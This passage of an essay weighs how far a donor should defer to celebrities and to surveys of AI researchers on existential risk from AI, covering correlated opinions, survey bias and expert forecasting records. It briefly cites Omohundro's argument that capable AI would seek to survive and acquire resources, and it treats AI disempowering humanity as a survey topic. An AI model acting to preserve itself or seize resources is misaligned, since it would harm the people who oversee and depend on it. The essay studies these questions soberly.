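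Gates comes closest of the three to having relevant expertise. Naam, who had worked at Microsoft, says he used to brief Gates regularly on progress in search, and The Week's *Bill Gates* quotes Gates as saying that without Microsoft's success he would probably be an AI researcher. But an interest in AI is not the same as experience working on it. Anyone who trusted Gates because of Microsoft's work on AI also had to consider the view of Eric Horvitz, a researcher at the company, who said he "fundamentally" didn't think humans would lose control of AI.

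Horvitz's reason was that "we will be very proactive" in how AI systems are put to use. That is a prediction about how companies and governments will behave, and a career in AI research doesn't obviously qualify anyone to make it. The reporter asked Ng whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, and remarked that he hadn't answered. Ng later said that AI might turn evil in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, and that he didn't know. Naam made an argument about markets, that there were strong reasons not to build a self-driving car with its own opinions because nobody would want one.

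So the AI researchers trespassed too, though not as far. The danger from advanced AI is a hybridized question if anything is, and they knew one of the fields it draws on, while Hawking and Musk knew less of what mattered. When Ng said that he saw no path from current software to a dangerous machine, a donor had good reason to prefer his word to Musk's. When he talked about centuries, she had much less. (Whether machine-learning skill counts as expertise on the long-run risk needs a fuller answer than this, and gets one later.)

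### Three opinions or one

An opinion from someone outside the field is still some evidence, and three such opinions should be stronger evidence than one. How much stronger depends on whether they were formed independently.

Musk's influence on Gates is the easiest to document, because Gates repeatedly acknowledged it. He named Musk in both of his January statements. In March, on stage with Musk, he agreed with him and, according to Tegmark (2015), in *Gates & Musk discuss AI*, called the Future of Life Institute's new research programme "absolutely fantastic". Musk had given that institute $10 million, about ten times the annual budget GiveWell reports for either MIRI or Bostrom's institute at Oxford. A year later, according to Hutt (2016), in *I agree with Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking about artificial intelligence*, Gates agreed with Musk and Hawking on Reddit, and that June he recommended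 Bostrom again. Gates may have thought the question through for himself, but he didn't publish any reasoning that would show it.

Musk plainly took a good deal from Bostrom, since he recommended the book in the same tweet as the warning about nuclear weapons. But he had already told CNBC in June that he was uneasy, so the book may have strengthened an existing worry.

Hawking's case is different, because he hadn't simply copied Bostrom, though he did belong to the same small circle. *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom (Khatchadourian, 2015), describes Hawking as echoing *Superintelligence*, but the Independent article came out two months before the book. It credits the idea of self-improving machines to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1965. In 2015 Hawking credited another argument, that almost any very capable AI would try to survive and acquire resources,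 to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. The Independent article named four places doing serious work, including Bostrom's institute, MIRI and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose advisory board included Hawking, Russell and Tegmark (University of Cambridge, 2014).

Statisticians have a formula for how many independent opinions a group of related ones is worth:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

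Suppose n people each make an estimate whose error has variance σ², and let r be the correlation between their errors, meaning how strongly they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The average of their estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The number of fully independent people whose average would be equally reliable is therefore n_eff = n/(1 + (n − 1)r). Three opinions count as three if r is 0, as 1.5 if r is 0.5, and as about 1.15 if r is 0.8. When r is high, adding people helps little, because n_eff can never exceed 1/r. With r at 0.8, a thousand more celebrities would still leave n_eff below 1.25.

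Nobody can measure r for these three men. If it differs from pair to pair, the donor can use the average. If she guesses 0.9 for Musk and Gates, and 0.5 for Hawking with each of them, the average is about 0.63, and the three count as about 1.3 independent opinions. Her guess should depend on how they read Bostrom as well as on whether they did. Three people test an argument fairly well if they check it separately, each looking for different mistakes, but not if they just find it exciting and pass it on. Nothing in the public statements suggests that the three men did much checking.

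Suppose the donor who began at 30% thinks a famous person is twice as likely to endorse the worry if it is sound than if it is not. Three independent endorsements would multiply her odds by eight and raise her probability to 77%. If the three endorsements count as only 1.15 independent ones, her odds roughly double and her probability rises to about 49%.

"Twice as likely" is generous, too. There are hundreds of famous scientists and businessmen, and reporters don't write headlines about the ones who are calm about AI, so we would probably have heard from three worried ones whether or not the worry was sound. If the ratio is 1.2 instead of 2, she moves from 30% to about 35%.

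A donor who relied on these warnings would also have to keep track of whether Hawking, Musk and Gates still believed them. Hawking never changed his mind, and his last book repeats the warning, according to the World Economic Forum's summary, *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018). But by July 2023 Gates was dismissing fears that AI could destroy humanity, according to *Bill Gates likens the rise of A.I. to nuclear weapons* (Pringle, 2023). A donor who had raised her estimate of AI risk because of Gates in 2015 should have lowered it again, even if she had heard no new argument.

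### A hearing and a good name

An endorsement can make a claim more probable, but it can also show that the claim deserves a hearing, which takes far less. An argument deserves a hearing if there is a reasonable chance that it survives inspection. If a very clever person has looked at it and found no obvious blunder, that is some evidence of such a chance. In 2007, as Alexander remembered it, people dismissed AI risk as something only crackpots believed. Hawking's agreement was enough to refute that, whatever he knew about machine learning.

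The three men were also mostly asking for their concerns to be examined. Gates wanted study, and the Independent article called for research. The Popular Science writer asked why "random, unsupported comments" from anyone, even Gates, should convince people. Such comments shouldn't convince anyone, but they are a good reason to spend a weekend reading the arguments. For the donor with $1,000, that means reading *Superintelligence* before she donates.

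A blogger at Econlib noticed that journalists could list very clever people who feared AI and very clever people who did not, much as they could list economists on both sides of the minimum wage. In economics, he knew such a split meant that nobody really had the answer. If the same was true of an existential threat, he was very worried. This reasoning is sound when both lists are made up of experts. But his list of worried people included Hawking, Musk and Gates, and if they are on it only because they are famous, the split is weak evidence about the state of knowledge in AI. His argument is much stronger with Russell, Legg and Sutton in their place.

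An endorsement can also make a subject respectable, so that people can raise it without embarrassment. That effect isn't evidence for anything, and it doesn't depend on whether the celebrity is right. Hawking, Musk and Gates probably mattered most in this way. In 2015 Edge.org's editors asked public intellectuals what they thought about machines that think, and nearly 200 people sent in essays. MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reproduces the prompt, which cites Bostrom and Hawking's headlines. On LessWrong, the person who posted Gates's interview found it reassuring mainly because Gates had "lots of resources" to spend on things he cared about, and another reader replied that AI might be eleventh on Gates's list of threats.

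The warnings may have made AI risk more respectable to the public but less so to researchers. Bengio told Popular Science that people in his field worried about fear-mongering, and that "crazy people" who believed the claims might target them. Hawking agreed with an AI teacher that the media often misrepresented what people had said. By May 2015 even the Future of Life Institute, which had Musk's money and Hawking on its advisory board, was directing readers to researchers instead. Krakovna (2015), in *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, noted the media's relentless focus on the three men and passed on Alexander's list of researchers.

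Russell reported that senior people in AI who had never voiced any concern in public were telling him privately that the field should take the issue very seriously. If he was right, some of them were waiting until it was safe to speak. A researcher who admitted to the worry in 2010 risked looking foolish, so he probably meant it. By 2016 Hawking and Gates had said the same thing, so a researcher risked less by saying it and donors learned a little less from hearing it. They could learn more than before from a researcher who still said he wasn't worried, because he could no longer be hiding his concern just to protect his reputation.

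## What polls of AI researchers found

In May 2015, Ramez Naam quoted four sceptics of AI risk. Scott Alexander answered in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* with a list of ten living researchers who took the subject seriously and two who had died, Alan Turing and I. J. Good. Neither man said how many people he had picked from, so a donor who read both lists could not tell how common either opinion was.

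A later survey drew on 1,634 authors from just two machine-learning conferences held in 2015. If 1% of them were very worried about AI risk and another 1% thought the subject was silly, each side could list 16 names, and we still wouldn't know what the other 98% thought.

The lists refute the extreme claims. Alexander included only prestigious researchers, so his list shows that some serious people were concerned, and Naam's shows that some weren't. But Alexander's criteria were loose. He wanted several strong statements about a near-term singularity (runaway growth in machine intelligence) "and/or" extreme risk, so his list includes the roboticist Hans Moravec, who expected machines to surpass people by 2050 and welcomed it.

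Alexander feared that the list would suggest two opposing camps. He pointed out that Yann LeCun, probably the most vocal sceptic, had said people still needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was very unlikely and very far off. That statement is good evidence of LeCun's own view, but learning what the field thought required asking a defined group the same question and reporting how many didn't answer.

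### What nobody had measured before 2014

In 2012, when Holden Karnofsky was drawing conclusions from the experts' silence, there was no recent poll of AI researchers at large about whether advanced AI was dangerous. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reviews the earlier polls and reports only one result about danger, from a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI researcher Donald Michie conducted in about 1972. Of those who answered a question about machines eventually taking over human affairs, about half called the risk negligible, most of the others called it substantial, and a few chose "overwhelming".

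The other early results that Müller and Bostrom give are about when AI would reach certain abilities, and they depend heavily on who was asked. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 100 of 123 voters said that machines would take more than 50 years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, or would never do it. The organisers didn't publish the votes. Three years later, 21 people at a conference on artificial general intelligence gave even odds of a machine passing the Turing test by 2040 and doing Nobel-quality research by 2045. These results don't show whether AI researchers dismissed the risk, so anyone who said before 2014 that they did or didn't was guessing.

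### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom sent out a questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 and published a short account of the results in 2014. They invited 549 people, and 170 (31%) answered. Among the respondents, 43 had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised, and 72 had attended meetings on artificial general intelligence that he and Bostrom hosted or organised at Oxford. Another 26 belonged to the Greek association of AI researchers. Only 29 came from a list of the 100 most-cited authors in AI.

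The questionnaire defined high-level machine intelligence as a machine that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents gave the years by which they thought there was a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it would exist. Then, assuming it would exist at some point, they divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)".

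The median respondent gave even odds by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075, and Alexander repeated these dates in his 2015 post. He also wrote that 75% of researchers believed superintelligence would follow within thirty years, but he misread the figure, which was the probability the median respondent gave. The dates exclude respondents who ticked "never". Only 4% did so for the 50% date, but 16.5% did for the 90% date, so 2075 is too early as a summary of the whole group's views.

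Müller and Bostrom's headline risk figure was a 31% chance that the result would be bad or extremely bad. But two thirds of the answers came from the two conference groups, whose members were either theorists or people committed to building general AI. On average, the general-AI group put the chance of existential catastrophe at 24%, the philosophy group at 18%, the most-cited authors at 8%, and the Greek researchers at 6%. Walsh (2017) similarly complained in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* that only the 29 respondents from the most-cited group were leading experts in AI.

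A donor who wanted the opinion of people who build AI should therefore have ignored the 31% and used the 8%. That figure comes from very few people, but an average estimate of an 8% chance of existential catastrophe is very different from the calm that Popular Science reported in 2015.

### Etzioni's single question

Oren Etzioni, one of Naam's four sceptics, objected to Bostrom's use of surveys and ran his own in 2016. He polled senior researchers honoured as Fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and asked them only when they thought we would achieve superintelligence. Of those who answered, 67.5% chose "More than 25 years", which Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon". His article appeared under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

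Stuart Russell had answered "more than 25 years" in the poll and was then counted among the experts who saw no threat. He and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, replied in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that Etzioni had not asked about a threat. They argued that a danger can be real even if it is more than 25 years away, as with climate change. They added that an equally fair headline would have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

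Dafoe and Russell were right about the question, and Etzioni's short response did not defend it. But they made Bostrom's rival poll sound stronger than it was. They wrote that more than half of his most-cited respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome, without mentioning that 71 of the 100 researchers in that group hadn't answered. The "on balance bad" category also includes many outcomes that would not threaten humanity's existence.

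### The 2016 survey of machine-learning authors

Dafoe had meanwhile helped run a much better poll. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed researchers who had published in 2015 at NIPS or ICML, two of the leading machine-learning conferences. Of the 1,634 researchers they contacted, 352 (21%) responded. They defined high-level machine intelligence more strictly than the earlier poll had, requiring unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median respondent put the chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, with human extinction as the example, at 5%, and the chance of an extremely good one at 20%.

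Survey respondents also judged whether an excerpt from Russell's version of the value alignment problem pointed at an important problem. About 70% thought it at least moderately important: 31% called it moderately important, 34% important, and 5% among the most important in the field. Another 19% thought it real but unimportant, and 11% said it wasn't a real problem. But 63% said that working on it now was less valuable or much less valuable than working on other problems in the field, and about 8% said it was more valuable. Asked how far society should prioritise AI safety research, 47% wanted it prioritised more than at present and 11% wanted it prioritised less.

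Alexander reviewed the results on Slate Star Codex in June 2017 and disclosed that Katja Grace, the lead author, was his girlfriend. He said that anyone who still claimed real AI researchers didn't believe in safety research was "now just empirically wrong". But he was puzzled that people could accept the argument and not treat it as urgent.

Bayesian Investor's *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) lists possible explanations for researchers' lack of alarm. Some respondents may have had something much milder than extinction in mind. Others may have weighed a tiny chance of helping against a large risk to their careers. The blogger's favourite explanation was that researchers expected the risks to be easier to handle once they understood AI better. He guessed that this might account for 30 to 60% of the puzzle. Researchers could reasonably believe this about a real danger, and it fits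 their answers better than the idea that they thought the problem was nonsense.

The answers to the question about value are also hard for a donor to use. Because the respondents were AI researchers, the question compared work on Russell's problem with other work in AI, whereas a donor is comparing it with malaria nets.

### The later surveys

AI Impacts, a research project that Grace leads, repeated the survey in 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported that the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was again 5%. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, found a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. AI Impacts gives that survey's median for an extremely bad outcome as 2%.

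For the fourth survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses in December 2024, all of people who had published at six leading venues the year before. The Hungarian business site Portfolio reported in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) that 2,052 people replied, about 10%, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

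| When asked | Respondents | Even odds of high-level machine intelligence by | Chance of the worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (most-cited authors only) | 29 | 2050 | 8% (mean) |
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% (median) |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% (median) |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% (median) |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% (median) |

The first row uses the easier definition of machine intelligence. In the last column, the first three rows refer to an "extremely bad" outcome, and the last two refer to AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

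The date by which researchers expected general AI hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months to October 2023. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) connects that jump to the release of ChatGPT. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether the recent shortening reflects real progress or just a habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2024 answer, 18 years, falls in that range, but such a habit would push the predicted date later with every survey, so researchers do seem to have been reacting to something they saw.

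### How the wording moved the answers

The surveys asked one group of respondents when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and another group when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. These are nearly the same question, since an occupation is a bundle of tasks. In 2016 the first group's answers gave a 50% chance within 45 years, and the second group's within 122 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, gives the 2023 dates as 2047 and 2116. The gap was still 56 years in the 2024 survey.

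Smaller changes to the questions also affected the answers. Respondents gave earlier dates when asked for the year in which the chance reaches 50% than when asked for the chance by a given year, although both questions trace the same curve. Grace and her co-authors could not tell which version was more accurate, so they averaged the results. In 2016, half the respondents gave the intelligence explosion argument at least about an even chance of being broadly correct. Yet the median estimate was only a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than humans within two years of matching them, which is roughly what the argument predicts. Alexander wrote of the experts that "everything they say contradicts each other and quite often themselves".

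The estimates of catastrophe varied much less with the wording of the question than the forecasts of timing, which differed by 69 years. A common complaint about the 2023 survey was that its extinction figure rested on one question. AI Impacts replied in its *FAQ* that everyone who finished the survey had answered two questions about outcomes of this kind, drawn from four versions, and that three of the versions gave a median of 5% and the fourth 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version, gave at least a 10% chance of such an outcome.

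All four versions still named a catastrophe and asked the respondent for its probability. A researcher with no opinion may well write 5% because zero looks arrogant. By contrast, Portfolio also describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% of those who answered an open question named existential risk as their main concern. In the 2024 survey, 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, against 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. The results are compatible, because a person can think a catastrophe 5% likely and worry mostly about something that is already happening.

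"Experts see a 10% risk" can also refer to quite different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts consulted by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody introduced more safeguards. The threshold was a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, so a very bad computer virus might meet it without killing anyone.

### What the missing answers could do

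People who think a subject is ridiculous may not fill in a questionnaire about it. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, refused to answer Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which he called biased and "a waste of time", and let them publish his reasons. They then emailed 28 other people who hadn't responded, pressing them to answer, and three did. Two of the three were from the most-cited list, and those two expected human-level AI sooner than the colleagues who had answered at once. Müller and Bostrom rightly say that three answers can't settle much.

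Grace and her colleagues tried to prevent the problem in 2016 by paying respondents and leaving the survey's content out of the invitation. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, though some were not that small. Respondents averaged about 2,700 citations and 8.6 years in the field, compared with about 4,500 citations and 11.1 years for non-respondents, so the survey leaned towards junior researchers. Seniority and citations didn't predict respondents' dates for human-level AI, which is reassuring about those dates, but the paper reports no such check for the estimates of risk.

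Self-selection can greatly skew results. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the organisers asked the audience an adapted version of the 2023 question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer of about 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. Self-selection probably explains a large part of the gap, but the audience was also a different population and answered more than two years later.

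About 10% of those invited to the 2024 survey replied, and 51% of the answers put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 5%, if all the people who did not reply would have put the chance below 10%, to about 95%, if they would all have put it at 10% or more.

But the extremes would require researchers to behave very oddly. If those who see at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to reply as the rest, they would make up about 34% of the field instead of 51%. For them to make up only 10%, they would have to have been more than nine times as likely to reply. In a survey that didn't advertise its subject, a twofold difference could easily arise, but a ninefold one is hard to imagine. If the invitation did give the subject away, a bigger bias is possible. The polls can't show that most researchers see a serious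 risk, but they make it very unlikely that hardly any do.

A large sample also does not protect against errors that the respondents share. By the formula for correlated opinions, 2,000 answers whose errors have a correlation of 0.1 carry about as much information as ten independent answers.

### What the median hides

In 2023, the question on extinction or disempowerment had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five researchers who answered 0%, 0%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce similar figures, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. Only one of the five would have given the median answer, and two would have put the chance at zero.

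The real answers were similarly spread out. In 2022, 48% of respondents reportedly gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while 25% gave zero. Anyone who saw only the median of 5% would have missed this disagreement. AI Impacts reports that 68% of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but that nearly half of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

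A donor who defers to the researchers still has to choose between their mean estimate, 16%, and their median, 5%. If she picked one researcher at random and adopted that person's probability, her overall chance of a bad outcome, by the researchers' estimates, would equal the mean, which is a case for using 16%. But a few answers of 90% can raise the mean a lot, and if she suspects that the people who gave them are careless or fanatical, the median limits their influence.

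The median can also move a lot when only a few answers change, because people tend to choose round numbers. It doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of respondents giving at least 10% was already somewhere between 41% and 51% on the 2023 extinction questions, as quoted by IFLScience, and it was 51% in 2024, so a few more people choosing 10% was enough to raise the median. Researchers probably did become somewhat more worried, but not nearly twice as worried.

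### Whether there was a dismissive consensus

No poll found that most AI researchers dismissed the danger itself. Michie's computer scientists split roughly in half in the 1970s, the most-cited authors put the chance of catastrophe at 8% on average in 2013, and by 2016 only about one respondent in nine thought Russell's problem was not real. A majority may have been dismissive before 2013 without anyone recording it. But when journalists said in 2015 that real AI researchers weren't worried, there was already a published poll that suggested otherwise.

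The sceptics were closer to the truth about how urgent researchers considered the problem. Most respondents in 2016 thought that work on Russell's problem could wait, or at least that other work in AI was more valuable, and only 5% put it among the most important problems in the field. Ng expressed this attitude rudely in his remark about overpopulation on Mars. The other side couldn't claim a consensus for *Superintelligence* either, since the median researcher saw a 5% chance of disaster and a large minority saw none.

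Karnofsky reasonably asked how much thought went into the answers. In the 2016 survey, 33% of those asked said they had thought little or very little about when human-level AI would arrive, and 39% said a lot or a great deal. That is better than he feared, but the question was about timing rather than risk. The 2025 survey of experts also found that many had little exposure to the basic ideas in AI safety.

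### What a faithful deferrer would have believed

In 2012 a donor who wanted to adopt AI researchers' view of the danger had only Michie's poll to rely on. She should have admitted that she didn't know what they thought and kept her own estimate. If she had inferred from the general silence that they saw no danger, as Karnofsky roughly did, the most-cited authors' answers would have contradicted her within about a year.

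By 2016, an effective altruist who deferred to machine-learning researchers could have formed definite views on AI risk, though the best evidence for them was not available until 2017. She would have thought human-level AI about as likely as not by 2060, give or take several decades. If it arrived, she would have put the chance of a disastrous outcome at around 5% using the median survey answer, or higher using the mean. She would have agreed that the value alignment problem was real and that society should do somewhat more about it, but not that it was urgent.

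Those beliefs are hard to reconcile. A 5% chance of something like extinction would justify a great deal of spending if the spending helped at all, so a donor who accepted the researchers' probability but judged the priorities herself might well have given to AI safety. One who also accepted their opinion about priorities would probably have given to something else. The first donor would still have had to give that opinion some weight, because the researchers know something about whether early work would help.

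In 2026, an effective altruist who adopted the researchers' opinions would believe that the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is 10%, or 18% by the mean, and that there is a 50% chance machines will outdo people at every task by 2042. She would also want more safety research, as 72% of the 2024 respondents did. She would have no settled opinion about slowing down, because 34% of respondents said a faster pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 29% chose the current pace and 34% a slower one.

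These answers date from December 2024, and the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Some of those people sound more alarmed than the academics. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than the researchers at the companies. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. A donor who had stayed neutral about the pace of AI development because of the 2024 figures would have to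 reconsider, after checking whether researchers had changed their minds or the newer survey had reached different people.

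## Whether machine-learning skill is expertise about long-run risk

A donor should adopt machine-learning researchers' opinions about AI risk only if their work makes them better than other people at judging it. They plainly know more than she does about training neural networks, but it is less clear that this knowledge helps anyone predict how AI will affect the world in 2060.

### How a layperson can recognise an expert

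In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can choose sensibly between two specialists who disagree. He defines an expert as someone who has many true beliefs about a subject and the skill to answer new questions about it correctly. A reputation for expertise is not enough, and neither is knowing slightly more than other people, whose beliefs about the subject may be mostly false.

By this definition, nobody can yet show that they are an expert on catastrophic AI risk, because nobody can check which beliefs about it are true. Goldman also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert thoroughly knows the evidence and arguments, and what the leading people think of them, but may still have the wrong answer. AI risk had experts of this kind by 2015, but they were the people who had read the arguments, which many excellent machine-learning researchers apparently had not done.

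Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use: the arguments the specialists give, how many other specialists agree with each, what other experts think of them (as reflected partly in their degrees and jobs), their interests and biases, and their track records. He compares the layperson to a juror who didn't see the crime but can find out whether a witness was there and has good eyesight.

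Suppose an effective altruist has to choose between Stuart Russell, who thinks the danger is real, and Andrew Ng, who thinks it too remote to work on. Both men have superb credentials, so credentials won't help her choose. Besides, a credential shows that established people in a field thought someone had mastered its basic methods and facts, and in 2015 those included very little about catastrophe. Counting the people on each side can also mislead her if their opinions aren't independent, as with Hawking, Musk and Gates. Goldman's example is a guru whose disciples believe whatever he believes.

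She can also listen to the two men argue. Goldman calls much of what specialists say "esoteric", meaning that a layperson can't tell whether it is true. But she may notice that only one of them always has an answer to the other's objections, and reasonably infer that he knows the subject better. Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression without that knowledge. Her remaining evidence is the two men's interests, which the next section covers, and their track records.

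### When practice makes judgement reliable

In some kinds of work, people never get the chance to build up a useful track record. In 2009 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to identify which kinds. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing that intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein admired the intuition of professionals such as fire commanders, but to their surprise, they mostly agreed. Their paper, *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, concludes that experience produces reliable intuition when the situation contains regular clues to what will happen and the person has had enough practice, with good feedback, to learn them.

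Nurses who look after very sick newborns meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Share traders fail the first condition, because if public information predicted a share's price, the price would already have moved. According to the paper, political forecasters fail it too. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts were no better than untrained newspaper readers at long-term political forecasts.

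People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. An early twentieth-century physician believed that he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true. He must have felt very sure of his ability, but Kahneman and Klein stress that confidence is a poor sign of accuracy.

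A machine-learning researcher gets excellent feedback on most of her work. She guesses that a change to the training method will help, runs the experiment, and sees the score within days or weeks. But nobody has practised telling safe superhuman systems from dangerous ones, because there haven't been any. If she predicts in 2015 that AI will be harmless in 2060, she has to wait 45 years to find out whether she was right.

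Kahneman and Klein think most professionals have "fractionated expertise": they are skilled at some parts of their job and not at others. Auditors may be good at checking what customers owe and much worse at spotting fraud, and weather forecasters predict rain better than hail. This differs from epistemic trespassing, because an auditor who misses a fraud is still working in their own field. Similarly, a researcher can be brilliant at building AI systems and poor at foreseeing their effects.

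However, the two conditions apply to intuition, and people can sometimes reason their way to a conclusion without practice. An astronomer who has never seen an asteroid hit a city can still calculate that one is going to, because the theory of orbits is very good. Neither side had a comparable theory of advanced AI. MIRI's staff had had no more feedback on superhuman machines than Ng, so Kahneman and Klein give the donor a reason to distrust both Ng's feeling that the danger was remote and Yudkowsky's feeling that it was grave.

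### How well experts have predicted AI

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants were experts in relevant subjects and "superforecasters", people who had made unusually accurate predictions in earlier contests about world politics. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that the median AI expert saw a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, against 0.38% for the median superforecaster. The tournament's experts included well-published AI researchers but also think-tank generalists who study existential risk, so their answers don't reflect only the views of people who build AI.

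By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that experts answering questions in their own field were about as accurate overall as superforecasters. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have been around the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant did not beat two simple formulas, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

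The table gives some of the results. The first four rows show the probability each group had assigned to outcomes that AI systems later achieved, and the last two show median forecasts for green technology.

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | Reached |
| Score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | Reached |
| Score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | Reached |
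| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Reached |
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, 2024 | $4.50/kg | $3.50/kg | $7.50/kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

Both groups underestimated AI and were too optimistic about green technology. The specialists were closer than the superforecasters on AI but further off on green technology, so the results don't clearly favour asking specialists. Perhaps people who work on a technology tend to expect a lot of it, and in 2022 high expectations happened to be right for AI but not for hydrogen, though six questions are too few to tell.

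The better forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero, so the results so far give the donor no good reason to prefer either the 3% estimate or the 0.38% estimate.

Experts underestimated AI again in a later survey. In November and December 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says this suggests that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader replied that the scores made the advance look larger than it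 was, since the test had only 15 problems. The four leading models at the time of the survey had solved one each, but three different problems between them, and GPT-5.2 solved five.

This panel also includes economists and policy researchers, and a high score on a programming test doesn't make a system dangerous. Still, experts had made the same mistake on different tests in 2022. A donor who relies on experts for the date of human-level AI should probably move that date somewhat earlier.

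Both groups have since moved in that direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that over about nine months to spring 2026, experts and superforecasters came to expect AI to have a greater impact. In a survey that ended in June, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, both groups thought a major AI-driven harm event more likely than not by 2050. Such an event could fall far short of extinction.

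### What eighty hours of argument changed

Scott Alexander suggested that the gap over extinction in the 2022 tournament arose because many participants hadn't really met the arguments about AI before, and a couple of months discussing them alongside a dozen other questions wasn't enough to absorb them. In April and May 2023 the institute gave a smaller group more time. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had all put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited 11 worried people, mostly AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject well. Open Philanthropy paid for the project, and its staff suggested some of the worried participants.

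The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried participant 31. The organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of the sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

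The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start of the project to 0.12% at the end. The worried group's median fell from 25% to 20%, but little of that fall was due to the sceptics' arguments. Of the six worried people who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because governments and the public had started to respond to AI, a change unrelated to the project.

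Part of the gap came from a strict definition of existential catastrophe, which required extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. But the sides were also far apart on whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within some five-year period before 2100. The median worried participant gave this a 32% chance, and the median sceptic gave it 1%.

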